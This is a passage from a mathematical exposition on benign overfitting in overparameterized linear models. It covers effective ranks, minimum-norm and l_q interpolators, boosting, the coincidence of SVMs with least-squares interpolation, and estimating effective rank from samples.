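For weights of norm at most $B$, the largest value of $g^\top\theta$ is $B\lVert g\rVert$. Its average, called the Gaussian width of the set of possible predictions, is about $B\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}$, and its fluctuations are at most of order $B\sqrt{\lambda_1}$. The squared ratio of $B\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}$ to $B\sqrt{\lambda_1}$ is $r_0$, so a large $r_0$ makes the bound predictable.

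To find a short interpolator, one looks for a short $\theta$ that meets the inequality. Suppose there is no signal, and try $\theta = \alpha g/\lVert g\rVert$. The right-hand side is then about $\alpha^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/n$. The left-hand side is $\sigma^2$ plus the error that these weights cause on new data, about $\alpha^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/R_0$. Solving for $\alpha$ gives

$$\alpha^2 \approx \frac{\sigma^2n}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}\cdot\frac1{1-n/R_0} .$$

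So $R_0$ determines how much extra length the weights need because fitting the noise itself causes errors.

In the running example with a coefficient of 1 on one large direction and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the interpolator has a squared norm of about 20.7. Multiplying this by $S_5/n = 0.05$ gives 1.03, and the actual total error is 1.04, so the main term is accurate when one knows the norm. The combined bound gives 1.5 because it adds the lengths of the signal and noise parts as if they were parallel. A more serious limitation is the constant in $\gamma$, which Koehler and colleagues show only to be at most 66. With that value, five head directions would require more than 20,000 samples. The term $\sqrt{k/n}$ in $\gamma$ is also larger than the $k/n$ of Bartlett and colleagues.

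The bound also covers interpolators slightly longer than the shortest one. For large $n$, an interpolator that is 10 per cent longer has a total error of at most about $1.21\sigma^2$. The error in the example comes close to this bound. A unit vector perpendicular to all 200 training inputs can have a component of 0.22 along a large direction, provided that its tail part cancels the effect of this component at every training input. The cancellation fails at new inputs, so the vector changes predictions there by a mean square of about 0.05. Adding enough of this vector to lengthen the interpolator by 10 per cent increases the error by about $0.2\sigma^2$.

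### The objection to uniform convergence

Many theorists had given up on uniform convergence bounds, which hold for a whole class of predictors at once, for interpolation. Koehler and colleagues recount that Nagarajan and Kolter raised doubts about these bounds in 2019 and that several later papers proved that particular forms fail.

In the running example without a signal, the interpolator has a norm of about $4.4\sigma$, but the ball of that radius also contains weight vectors along the five large directions. In 200 samples, some combination of these directions has a sample variance of about 0.7, although its true variance is 1. A weight vector of length $4.4\sigma$ along that combination has a test error nearly $6\sigma^2$ above its training error. If the sample grows while the tail trace stays at 10, this gap grows like $\sqrt n$. A bound on this gap that holds for every vector in the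 ball would therefore be useless.

However, that vector has a training error of about $15\sigma^2$, and the bound of Koehler and colleagues covers only predictors with zero training error. Among those predictors, the gap stays close to $\sigma^2$.

Bartlett and Long proved that no tight bound on the excess risk can depend only on the learned predictor and the sample size, which seems to rule out even this. Koehler and colleagues reply that the theorem covers only bounds that don't use the training error or the noise level. Their own bound relies on the training error being zero, and it limits the total error instead of the excess risk.

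### Effective ranks for other norms

Some training algorithms favour other norms. Mirror descent, a generalisation of gradient descent, can find the interpolator with the smallest $\ell_q$ norm, $\lVert\theta\rVert_q = (\sum_i\lvert\theta_i\rvert^q)^{1/q}$, for any $q > 1$. A smaller $q$ favours weight vectors with a few large entries. These norms depend on the coordinate axes, so suppose that the features are uncorrelated, which makes the axes eigenvectors of $\Sigma$.

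For a norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert$, let $\lVert x\rVert_\ast$ be the largest value of $x^\top\theta$ over weights of norm at most 1, and let $v$ be a weight vector that attains it. Koehler and colleagues define

$$r = \left(\frac{\mathbb E\lVert x\rVert_\ast}{\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert\le1}\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}}\right)^2, \qquad R = \left(\frac{\mathbb E\lVert x\rVert_\ast}{\mathbb E\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}}\right)^2 ,$$

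and apply both to the tail. The numerator measures how far weights of norm 1 can move the prediction at a training input. The denominators measure how much such weights disturb predictions at new inputs, for the worst weight vector in $r$ and for the one that fits the noise at $x$ in $R$. Therefore $R$ is never smaller than $r$. With the Euclidean norm, $v$ is $x$ divided by its length, and the two definitions nearly agree with the usual effective ranks.

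For the 20,000 equal small directions of the running example, the definitions give roughly the following values.

| $q$ | $r$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 17,000 |
| 1.2 | 67 | 4,800 |
| 1 | 18 | 18 |

The two ranks differ below $q = 2$ because weight vectors with the same $\ell_q$ norm can then have different Euclidean lengths, and Euclidean length determines the harm when all variances are equal. A vector of norm 1 along a single axis has length 1, while one spread evenly over $m$ coordinates has length $m^{1/2-1/q}$, which is 0.19 for $q = 1.5$ and $m = 20{,}000$. Weights that fit noise are spread over many coordinates, so they do much less harm than the worst case. Up to constants that depend on $q$, the ratio $R/r$ is $m^{(2-q)/q}$. At $q = 1$ this advantage disappears because the vector $v$ puts all its weight on the largest coordinate of $x$, and both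 ranks shrink to about $2\ln m$.

Adamczak and colleagues extended the theory for $q > 1$ beyond Gaussian data in October 2026. For $1 < q \le 2$, with $q'$ defined by $1/q+1/q' = 1$, their two ranks are, up to constants,

$$r \asymp \frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^{q'/2}\big)^{2/q'}}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R \asymp \frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^{q'/2}\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^{q'}} .$$

Setting $q = q' = 2$ gives $r_k$ and $R_k$. The division of labour also carries over. The sample size must be at most a small multiple of $r$, so that a version of the Dvoretzky–Milman theorem controls the tail, and the cost of the noise is of order $\sigma^2n/R$. Overfitting is then benign if $k/n$, $n/R$ and the variance of the tail signal go to zero, and if

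$$\lVert\theta^\ast_{\le k}\rVert_q\,\frac{\mathbb E\lVert x_{>k}\rVert_\ast}{\sqrt n}\to0 .$$

The last condition limits how much the interpolator shrinks the head coefficients. For a unit coefficient on a large direction in the running example, its left-hand side is 0.22 with the Euclidean norm and 0.05 with $q = 1.5$. The noise ratio $n/R$ rises only from 0.010 to 0.012. However, lowering $q$ reduces the other rank, $r$, from a hundred times the sample size to five times. It also narrows the choice of spectra. For power laws $i^{-\alpha}$, the conditions can hold only if $\alpha$ is at most $2(q-1)/q$, which is 1 for the Euclidean norm and 2/3 for $q = 1.5$.

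These conditions are sufficient but can be far from necessary, as an earlier result shows. As Adamczak and colleagues recount, Donhauser and colleagues studied the identity covariance with a signal in a single coordinate. The minimum Euclidean norm interpolator never does well here, but for $q$ between 1 and 2, the excess risk of the minimum $\ell_q$ norm interpolator vanishes if $p$ is much larger than $n$ but much smaller than $n^{q'/2}$, apart from logarithmic factors. In that range $r$ is below the sample size. The interpolator recovers the signal because the norm favors sparse weights, an effect that cannot be detected from the covariance alone.

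### The $\ell_1$ norm and boosting

The rank condition is hardest to satisfy for the $\ell_1$ norm. The tail would need about $e^{100}$ directions to make $2\ln m$ as large as 200. Koehler and colleagues prove that the minimum-$\ell_1$ interpolator can be benign, but their proof requires $\ln p$ to grow faster than $n$. They left open whether their conditions are necessary.

A calculation by Su, Li and Liu (2026), in *When Does ℓ2-Boosting Overfit Benignly?*, shows that they are not. Boosting builds a predictor step by step, each time adjusting the weight of the feature that correlates most with the remaining errors. With squared error and very small steps, it converges to the minimum-$\ell_1$ interpolator. For $p$ equal eigenvalues and no signal, Su and colleagues find a noise error of order

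$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\ln(p/n)}$$

when $p/n$ grows without limit. The error does vanish, then, even with far fewer than $e^n$ features, but very slowly.

Their equations show why. Each coordinate of the interpolator behaves like a standard normal number $z$ after soft thresholding, which sets $z$ to zero if $\lvert z\rvert \le t$ and otherwise moves it towards zero by $t$. The threshold satisfies

$$p\;\mathbb P(\lvert z\rvert>t) = n ,$$

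so about $n$ weights stay nonzero. With 20,000 features and 200 samples, $t$ is about 2.6, and the noise ends up in the 1 per cent of features that happen to correlate best with it. Weights on so few features cannot average out at a new input the way 20,000 small ones do.

The same method covers covariances with a few large eigenvalues followed by a flat tail. In the running example without a signal, it gives a noise error of about $0.26\sigma^2$, eight times the $0.033\sigma^2$ of the Euclidean interpolator. Halving the error requires squaring the number of tail directions per sample. Su and colleagues therefore recommend stopping before the fit is exact. Their stopping rule achieves the best possible rate for prediction at the training inputs if the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights stays within a constant factor of the true weights' norm. They assume this condition without proving it.

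### Why labels can be right when numbers are wrong

A classifier that outputs the sign of $x^\top\hat\theta$ gives the same labels if $\hat\theta$ is divided by any positive constant. Shrinkage alone can therefore ruin a regression without affecting classification. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, fitted the minimum-norm interpolator to labels of $+1$ and $-1$ that were the signs of a linear function, some of them flipped. They proved that the interpolator can succeed at both regression and classification, only at classification, or at neither, depending on the spectrum.

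Their analysis follows two quantities. Survival is the share of the true coefficient that remains in the estimate, and contamination is the typical size of the contribution from all other features. If the signal lies along one eigenvector and the features are Gaussian, the prediction is $sa+cb$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent standard normal numbers and the true label is the sign of $a$. The two signs differ with probability

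$$\frac1\pi\arctan\frac cs .$$

Regression needs survival close to 1 and contamination close to 0. For classification it is enough that the ratio $c/s$ is small.

Suppose the running example had two million small directions instead of 20,000, each still with variance 0.0005. The tail trace is then 1,000 and the implicit ridge is 5. The interpolator shrinks a regression coefficient on a large direction to about a sixth of its true value and loses about 70 per cent of the signal's variance. But if the same direction determines the labels, the interpolator mislabels only about 5.5 per cent of new points.

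When shrinkage is this severe, survival is about $n/r$ and contamination about $\sqrt{n/R}$, where $r$ is the trace divided by the eigenvalue of the signal direction and $R$ is the larger effective rank of all the other directions. Up to a constant, their ratio is

$$\frac sc \approx \frac{\sqrt{nR}}{r} .$$

Regression requires $r$ to be much smaller than $n$, whereas classification only requires it to be much smaller than $\sqrt{nR}$. A very flat tail makes the classification requirement far easier to meet. With the identity covariance, $r$ and $R$ both equal roughly $p$, so the ratio of $\sqrt{nR}$ to $r$ is roughly $\sqrt{n/p}$, and both tasks fail. Liu and Xia show that, because the requirements differ, joining two sets of features can make interpolation benign for classification while it stays harmful for regression.

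### Two clusters

In the model of Tsigler and colleagues, the classes are two clusters with centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The researchers flip a small fraction $\eta$ of the training labels and fit the minimum-norm interpolator $w$ to the result. For Gaussian clusters, $w$ mislabels a new point with probability $\Phi(-\rho)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and

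$$\rho = \frac{\mu^\top w}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}} .$$

In regression, the true weights affect only the responses, and a direction in which the inputs barely vary provides little information about them. But in classification, the cluster mean $\mu$ is part of every input, and low variance around it makes it easier to detect. A cluster mean that lies entirely in the tail can therefore give arbitrarily accurate labels.

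With $\tau = S_k/n$ for the implicit ridge, three sums determine the result:

$$M = \sum_i\frac{\mu_i^2}{\lambda_i+\tau}, \qquad D^2 = \sum_i\frac{\lambda_i\mu_i^2}{(\lambda_i+\tau)^2}, \qquad V = \frac1n\sum_i\left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\tau}\right)^2 .$$

$V$ is the smooth estimate of the noise error in regression, with $\sigma^2 = 1$. $M$ and $D$ come from the vector $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$, a ridge version of the best possible direction $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. $M$ grows with the square of the distance between the clusters, $D$ grows in proportion to that distance, and $V$ does not depend on it. This produces the following regimes.

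| Size of $\mu$ | Bound on $\rho$, up to constants |
|---|---|
| $M$ below order $D/\sqrt n$ | no useful guarantee |
| small | $M/\sqrt V$ |
| medium | $M/D$ |
| large, with flipped labels | $1/\sqrt V$ |

If no labels are flipped, the bound stays at $M/D$ for all large $\mu$. When some are flipped, the medium regime may be missing, depending on the orientation of $\mu$ relative to the eigenvectors. Tsigler and colleagues prove that the bounds are sharp when no labels are flipped, and they expect but do not prove the same with flips.

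For a cluster mean of length 0.2 along one of the small directions of the running example, $M$ is 0.79, $D$ is 0.09 and $\sqrt V$ is 0.18. The parts of $w$ that produce $D$ and $\sqrt V$ are nearly uncorrelated, so $D^2$ and $V$ add, and $\rho$ is about 4. The interpolator then mislabels fewer than one new point in 10,000, although it would lose almost all of a regression signal in the same direction.

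In the last regime, the condition for benign overfitting is that $V$ goes to zero. This is the same as requiring that $k/n+n/R_k$ goes to zero, so the conditions equal those for harmless noise in regression. The reason is that flipped labels are noise that the interpolator has to fit. One can write the flipped labels as $1-2\eta$ times the true ones plus a remainder with variance $4\eta(1-\eta)$. If the clusters are very far apart, weights along $\mu$ reproduce the first part at almost no cost, and the rest of $w$ fits the remainder as it would fit regression noise. This gives

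$$\rho \approx \frac{1-2\eta}{\sqrt{4\eta(1-\eta)\,V}} ,$$

with the regression noise error in place of $V$ when the smooth estimate is inaccurate. With 10 per cent of the labels flipped, $\rho$ levels off at about 7 in the running example, which means practically no mistakes. In the harmful problem with 400 equal eigenvalues, it levels off at 1.3, and the interpolator mislabels 9 per cent of new points no matter how far apart the clusters are.

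### When every training point is a support vector

People seldom train classifiers by fitting labels exactly with least squares. They more often use a support vector machine, which finds the shortest $w$ with $y_i\,x_i^\top w \ge 1$ for every training point. The points where equality holds are the support vectors, and they alone determine $w$. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, another standard method, converges to the same direction when some linear rule separates the classes.

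The least-squares interpolator meets every margin constraint with equality, so it coincides with the support vector machine exactly when all training points are support vectors. Hsu and colleagues show that the two solutions agree if every entry of $K^{-1}\mathbf y$, where $K = XX^\top$ is the Gram matrix, has the same sign as the corresponding label. When the effective rank is high, $K$ is close to a multiple of the identity, so $K^{-1}\mathbf y$ is close to a multiple of $\mathbf y$ and the signs tend to match.

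They have to match at all $n$ points, however, which requires a somewhat higher rank. Inverting $K$ in blocks shows that the $i$th sign is right exactly when

$$y_i\,x_i^\top\hat\theta_{-i} < 1 ,$$

where $\hat\theta_{-i}$ is the minimum-norm interpolator of the other points. If the labels have nothing to do with the inputs and the covariance is the identity in $p$ dimensions, this prediction is roughly normal with standard deviation $\sqrt{n/p}$. The largest of $n$ such numbers is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}\,\sqrt{n/p}$, which is below 1 if

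$$p > 2n\ln n .$$

Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021) proved in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* that the transition for standard Gaussian features occurs at the threshold this heuristic gives.

For 200 samples, the threshold is about 2,100 dimensions. This agrees with an older formula by Buhot and Gordon, which Hsu and colleagues quote. The formula implies that the average number of points that are not support vectors falls from about six in 1,000 dimensions to about 0.3 in 2,000.

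A high-rank tail does not guarantee that the two solutions coincide if the labels depend on the head. Suppose the sign of one large coordinate determines the labels in the running example. The interpolator learns that coordinate well, so its prediction at a left-out point exceeds 1 whenever the coordinate is large, which happens for about a fifth of the points. The two solutions therefore differ. Guarantees that cover such labels need a high effective rank for the whole covariance. Tsigler and colleagues observe that most earlier results on this phenomenon correspond to the case without a head.

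The coincidence also undermines two older explanations of why support vector machines work. One bounds the error by the fraction of training points that are support vectors, which is useless when every point is a support vector. The other uses the margin, the distance between the separating plane and the nearest training points. According to Hsu and colleagues, the margin bounds never fall below a fixed constant in these settings, even where the classifier predicts well.

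Ardeshir and colleagues conjecture that when the $\ell_1$ norm replaces the Euclidean norm, all points become support vectors only in much higher dimensions.

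## Can effective rank be measured from data?

The calculations so far used the true eigenvalues of $\Sigma$, which an analyst rarely knows. The eigenvalues of the sample covariance $\hat\Sigma = X^\top X/n$ cannot replace them when checking for benign overfitting, which requires tail effective ranks far above $n$. As Koltchinskii and Lounici note, $\hat\Sigma$ has rank at most $n$. Once its $k$ largest eigenvalues are removed, its effective ranks are at most $n-k$. The resulting estimate of $n/R_k$ is never below 1, so an analyst who relied on it would conclude that fitting noise does harm in every dataset.

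### The bias of the plug-in estimate

For Gaussian data with mean zero, the average squared length of the inputs is an unbiased estimate of $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$. The trouble lies in the sum of squared eigenvalues, for which the sample covariance gives

$$\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma^2) = \frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(x_i^\top x_j)^2 .$$

The $n(n-1)$ terms with $i \ne j$ each have mean $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$. The $n$ terms with $i = j$ are squares of squared lengths, with mean $(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2+2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$. Adding them up gives

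$$\mathbb E\,\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma^2) = \Big(1+\frac1n\Big)\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)+\frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2}{n} .$$

Dividing by $(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2$ shows that the plug-in estimate of $R_0$ is roughly $1/(1/R_0+1/n)$. With 200 samples, the estimate is about 198 for the 20,000 equal small eigenvalues of the running example, where $R_0$ is 20,000. It would be about 182 if $R_0$ were 2,000, and almost exactly 200 if $R_0$ were 200,000. For the whole covariance of the example, where $R_0$ is 45, the estimate is about 37.

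Neuroscientists face the same bias twice, because they record only some of the neurons and show only some of the possible stimuli. For $n$ inputs and $m$ recorded features, *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* derives the approximation

$$\frac1{\text{plug-in}} \approx \frac1{R_0}+\frac1n+\frac1m .$$

It assumes that all inputs have similar lengths and that all features do too. If the lengths vary, the bias grows as though there were fewer inputs. For example, if half of 200 inputs are randomly set to zero, the bias is the same as with 100 inputs.

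### Using only pairs of distinct samples

The terms with $i = j$ cause almost all of the bias, so the remedy is to leave them out:

$$\hat Q = \frac1{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}(x_i^\top x_j)^2 .$$

$\hat Q$ is an unbiased estimate of $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$ for any independent inputs with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, Gaussian or not. Dividing the square of the estimated trace by $\hat Q$ gives a corrected estimate of $R_0$. This estimate is still slightly biased because it is a ratio of estimates, but the remaining bias is usually negligible compared with the bias the correction removes.

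Li and Chen (2012), in *Two sample tests for high-dimensional covariance matrices*, used such estimates to compare the covariances of two groups when there are far more features than samples. For Gaussian data, the variance of $\hat Q$ is, to leading order,

$$\frac{4\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)^2}{n^2}+\frac{8\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^4)}{n} .$$

*Optimal hypothesis testing for high dimensional covariance matrices* (Cai and Ma, 2012) proves an exact formula with the same structure for a closely related statistic.

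For the 20,000 small directions, the second term is negligible and the relative error of $\hat Q$ is about $2/n$, or 1 per cent. Two hundred samples are enough to measure an effective rank of 20,000 to within about 1 per cent because they form 19,900 pairs, and each pair gives a nearly independent estimate. A few strong directions make the estimate less accurate. For the whole covariance of the running example, the relative error is 9 per cent for $\hat Q$ and about 6 per cent for the estimate of $R_0$. Since $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^4)$ is at most $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)^2$, the relative error of $\hat Q$ with 200 Gaussian samples is at most about 20 per cent for any covariance, in any number of dimensions.

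### When the mean is unknown

An unknown mean can ruin the estimate because it acts like one very strong extra direction. If the mean vector in the small directions has length 1, its squared length is only a tenth of the total variance in those directions, but the formula above returns about 120 instead of 20,000.

*Covariance matrix testing in high dimension using random projections* (2020) sets out corrections for both parts of the ratio, due to Chen, Zhang and Zhong. With bars for averages over distinct indices, they are

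$$\hat T = \overline{\lVert x_i\rVert^2}-\overline{x_i^\top x_j}, \qquad \hat Q = \overline{(x_i^\top x_j)^2}-2\,\overline{x_i^\top x_j\,x_j^\top x_k}+\overline{x_i^\top x_j\,x_k^\top x_l} .$$

The estimate of $R_0$ is $\hat T^2/\hat Q$. The same ratio appears in a test of whether all $p$ eigenvalues are equal, because $p\,\hat Q/\hat T^2-1$ is close to zero when they are.

The sums over three and four distinct samples appear to need a lot of computation. Li and Chen suggest subtracting the sample mean first and computing only the first average, which introduces some bias. This bias is large for a very flat spectrum. After centring, the inner product of two different samples averages $-\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/n$, which adds about $(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2/n^2$ to $\hat Q$. In the 20,000 small directions this is half of $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$, so the shortcut returns about 13,400. The shortcut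 is accurate only if $R_0$ is far below $n^2$.

The shortcut is also unnecessary. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* rewrites the sums over distinct indices as combinations of ordinary sums, so the exact estimate takes about as long to compute as the plug-in one. Subtracting the samples in pairs is even simpler. The 100 differences have mean zero and covariance $2\Sigma$, so their effective ranks are those of $\Sigma$, and the error rises only to about 2 per cent.

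### Tests of the corrected estimate

The same paper tested its estimator on synthetic data with a true dimension of 50. With 100 inputs and 100 features, the approximation above gives a plug-in value of about 25. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes, with a small bias for very few inputs or features.

Nobody knows the true dimension of real recordings, so the estimates were compared by how much they changed when only part of the data was used. In four sets of brain recordings from mice, macaques and humans, the corrected estimate changed least. It also gave stable values for one layer of the language model Llama 3, where the plug-in estimate rose with the number of sentences.

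Measurement noise biases the estimate in the other direction. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) averages a language model's internal state for each token over many contexts. The remaining noise adds roughly the same variance in every direction, which pushes the participation ratio up towards the full number of dimensions. The variance behind this noise differed by a factor of 700 between training runs, so comparing runs without correcting for it could mislead. Splitting the contexts into two halves and using the covariance between the two sets of averages corrects the bias, because independent noise cancels.

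For benign overfitting, however, the estimate should include the feature noise if the regression model will receive the same noisy features, because the noise then forms part of the tail of the covariance spectrum that absorbs errors in the responses. An analyst should remove it only if the model will receive cleaner inputs.

### Why the tail ranks are harder

Estimating $R_k$ requires removing the head first, but subtracting the head's contribution from $\hat Q$ does not work. In the running example, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$ is 5.005, and the tail contributes only 0.005 of it. The standard error of $\hat Q$ is about 0.45, which is 90 times the tail's contribution.

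Projecting the data away from the estimated head directions also fails. Suppose the five directions are estimated from 100 samples. The tail adds about $10/100 = 0.1$ to each head variance of 1, and about 9 per cent of each estimated direction lies in the tail, so the projection leaves about 9 per cent of the head variance in the data. On the other 100 samples, the corrected formula would give a tail rank of about 2,300 instead of 20,000.

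It works much better to remove the head from the Gram matrix. Its five largest eigenvalues stand far above the other 195. Dropping them leaves approximately the Gram matrix of $m = 195$ samples from the tail alone. For Gaussian data, the squared deviations of these eigenvalues $\mu_j$ from their mean $\bar\mu$ add up, on average, to $(m-1)(m+2)$ times the tail's sum of squared eigenvalues. This follows from the same moments as the plug-in bias. The estimate is therefore

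$$\hat R_k = \frac{(m-1)(m+2)\,\bar\mu^2}{\sum_j(\mu_j-\bar\mu)^2} .$$

In the example, the 195 eigenvalues have a mean of about 10 and a standard deviation of about 1, which gives the correct 20,000. The method needs a clear gap between head and tail. The eigenvalues $1/i$ have no such gap, so the result depends on where one separates head from tail.

The smaller rank, $r_k$, requires the largest tail eigenvalue, which is much harder to estimate. The sample covariance gives 0.06 for this eigenvalue, when the true value is 0.0005, so the plug-in value of $r_5$ is about 160. *Two-sample tests for high-dimension, strongly spiked eigenvalue models* (2016) gives conditions under which the ratio of the true eigenvalue to the sample eigenvalue tends to zero and the sample eigenvector becomes perpendicular to the true one.

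Splitting the sample helps somewhat. *Distance-based classifier by data transformation for high-dimension, strongly spiked eigenvalue models* (2017) describes a method that uses only the matrix of inner products between two halves of the data and takes its singular values as estimates of the eigenvalues. In the running example, this lowers the estimate of the largest tail eigenvalue from 0.06 to about 0.014, which is still 28 times too high.

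A lower bound on $r_k$ is often sufficient. Random matrix theory implies that a single tail direction in the example would produce a separate sample eigenvalue if its variance exceeded about 0.0055, or 11 times that of its neighbours. If no such eigenvalue appears, $r_5$ is at least about $10/0.0055$, or 1,800. That is nine times the sample size, so $r_k \ge bn$ holds at $k = 5$ for every $b$ up to 9. The split index $k^\ast$ is then the number of separate sample eigenvalues.

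### Recovering the whole spectrum

If there is no gap, one can try to reconstruct all the eigenvalues. Kong and Valiant (2016), in *Spectrum Estimation from Samples*, extend the idea of distinct samples to higher powers. For three different samples, the product

$$(x_1^\top x_2)(x_2^\top x_3)(x_3^\top x_1)$$

has mean $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^3)$, and a cycle of $q$ different samples gives $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^q)$ in the same way. Averaging over all cycles is too slow for large $q$, so they average only over those whose sample numbers increase. This takes a few matrix multiplications, after setting the diagonal and lower half of the Gram matrix to zero in all but one factor. A linear programme then finds a list of eigenvalues that matches the estimated sums.

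The number of samples needed for the $q$th sum grows as $p^{1-2/q}$, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For $q = 2$, the number does not depend on the dimension. For $p = 20{,}000$, it is about 27 for the third sum, 141 for the fourth and 740 for the sixth, ignoring constants that grow quickly with $q$.

Earlier methods inverted the Marchenko–Pastur law, which relates true and sample eigenvalues when $n$ and $p$ grow in proportion. Kong and Valiant argue that this approach is poorly suited to samples much smaller than the dimension, whereas their estimate converges even when $n = p/\log p$.

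Their guarantee is too coarse for the tail of the running example. It limits the average error per eigenvalue to a fraction of the largest one, and with $q$ sums this fraction shrinks only as $1/q$. Two different spectra can agree on the first $q-2$ sums and still differ by more than $1/(2q)$ of the range on average. Setting all 20,000 small eigenvalues to zero would cause an average error of 0.0005, so ruling out a zero tail would take about a thousand sums.

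### More inputs, or no effective rank at all

Effective ranks depend only on the inputs, so unlabelled inputs are just as useful as labelled ones for estimating them. The sample size $n$ in $k/n+n/R_k$ is still the number of labelled samples that the model will fit. For the 20,000 small directions, the plug-in estimate of $R_0$ needs about 200,000 inputs to come within 10 per cent of the true value, while the corrected estimate needs far fewer than 200. Measuring the largest tail eigenvalue to within 10 per cent would take more than 8 million inputs.

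An analyst who only wants to know the harm from fitted noise can avoid effective rank altogether. By the earlier approximations for the Gram matrix $A$, the effective regularisation $\kappa$ is about $1/\mathrm{tr}(A^{-1})$, and $\kappa^2\,\mathrm{tr}(A^{-2})$ is about $1/(n-\mathrm{df}_2)$. Together they turn the formula for the noise error into

$$\frac{\text{noise error}}{\sigma^2} \approx \frac{n\,\mathrm{tr}(A^{-2})}{\mathrm{tr}(A^{-1})^2}-1 .$$

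The right-hand side is the squared relative standard deviation of the numbers $1/\mu_j$, where $\mu_j$ now runs over all $n$ Gram eigenvalues. In the running example, $\mathrm{tr}(A^{-1})$ is about 19.7, which gives nearly the same $\kappa$ and noise error as the true eigenvalues do. The agreement is similar for the eigenvalues $1/i$, which have no gap. The calculation needs no cut or responses, but it is only as accurate as the approximation behind it.

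When the responses $\mathbf y$ are available, generalised cross-validation uses $n\,\mathbf y^\top A^{-2}\mathbf y/\mathrm{tr}(A^{-1})^2$ to estimate the total squared error on new data, including the part due to the signal. A held-out test set measures the same error more directly.

### A short procedure

1. Put the features in the units that the model will use, remove duplicate inputs and subtract the mean.
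2. Compute the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. Centring makes one of them exactly zero, so leave it out and reduce $n$ by 1 in the formulas that use these eigenvalues.
3. Estimate the noise error from the inverse eigenvalues.
4. If $k$ eigenvalues clearly stand apart, drop them, compute $\hat R_k$ and check that $k/n+n/\hat R_k$ roughly agrees with step 3.
5. Compare the implicit ridge, $\bar\mu/n$, with the head eigenvalues to see how much the model will shrink the signal there. The inputs alone cannot show whether the signal lies in the head.
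6. Repeat the estimate of $R_0$ with the distinct-sample formula on random halves of the data.

If an estimate of $R_0$ roughly halves when the sample is halved, it is still measuring the sample size. If $\hat R_k$ changes greatly when $k$ changes by one, there is no clear boundary between head and tail, and only step 3 is usable.

The squared lengths of the inputs provide another check. For Gaussian data, their relative variance is $2/R_0$, so a much larger value suggests heavy tails or coordinates that grow and shrink together. In that case, the estimate of $R_0$ may still be right, but the error formulas may not apply.

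Dependent samples, such as neighbouring video frames, can badly distort the estimate because the correction assumes independence. In a set of 200 samples from the small directions, one duplicated input lowers the estimate of $R_0$ from 20,000 to about 10,000.

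## Does the result hold for non-Gaussian features, kernels and neural networks?

The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues covers some non-Gaussian features, provided that the inputs, once rotated onto the eigenvectors and rescaled, have independent coordinates with sub-Gaussian tails. Real features rarely meet this condition, because pixels in an image and units in a network layer depend on one another in ways that no rotation removes. Later theorems require much weaker conditions, but they still require more than the eigenvalues, because two sets of features can have the same covariance and very different noise errors.

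### What can replace independence

Tsigler and Bartlett dropped independence and assumed instead that the tail Gram matrix has a bounded condition number. To see when this holds, suppose that the samples are independent of each other and that every projection of a rescaled input is sub-Gaussian, while its coordinates may depend on one another. The inner products between different samples then form a matrix whose norm is, with high probability, at most a constant times

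$$S_k\left(\sqrt{\frac{n}{R_k}}+\frac{n}{r_k}\right) .$$

If both tail ranks are far above $n$, this is small compared with the tail trace $S_k$. That leaves the diagonal of the Gram matrix, whose entries are the squared lengths of the tail parts. The inequality of Hsu, Kakade and Zhang prevents these entries from being much larger than average, so only unusually small ones can cause a problem. A small-ball condition excludes them by requiring that the squared length almost never falls below some fixed fraction of its mean.

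The upper bound on the tail's share of the noise error requires even less, because it uses only the smallest eigenvalue of the tail Gram matrix. A small-ball condition that covers all combinations of the training inputs at once is enough by itself.

Lecué and Shang obtain the same rate as for Gaussian data without requiring sub-Gaussian tails, assuming only that the projections of the inputs have about $\log n$ finite moments and the noise has more than four. For 200 samples, $\log n$ is about 5, so the theorem allows tails far heavier than Gaussian ones. They treat the Gaussian model as a benchmark and say that it probably does not reflect real data. In their work on classification, Tsigler and colleagues assume the necessary concentration inequalities instead of deriving them from a distribution.

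### Inputs of unequal length

A simple change to the running example shows what goes wrong without control of the lengths. Multiply each Gaussian input $g_j$ by a random number $s_j$ that is independent of it and has $\mathbb E s_j^2 = 1$. The covariance stays the same, and so do $k^\ast$ and all the effective ranks. But the equation $s_j\,g_j^\top\theta = y_j$ is equivalent to

$$g_j^\top\theta = \frac{y_j}{s_j} = g_j^\top\theta^\ast+\frac{\varepsilon_j}{s_j} ,$$

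so the interpolator is the one for the original Gaussian inputs with noise $\varepsilon_j/s_j$. The average noise error is therefore multiplied by the average of $1/s_j^2$. By Jensen's inequality, the expected value of this factor is at least 1, so unequal lengths can only increase the expected noise error.

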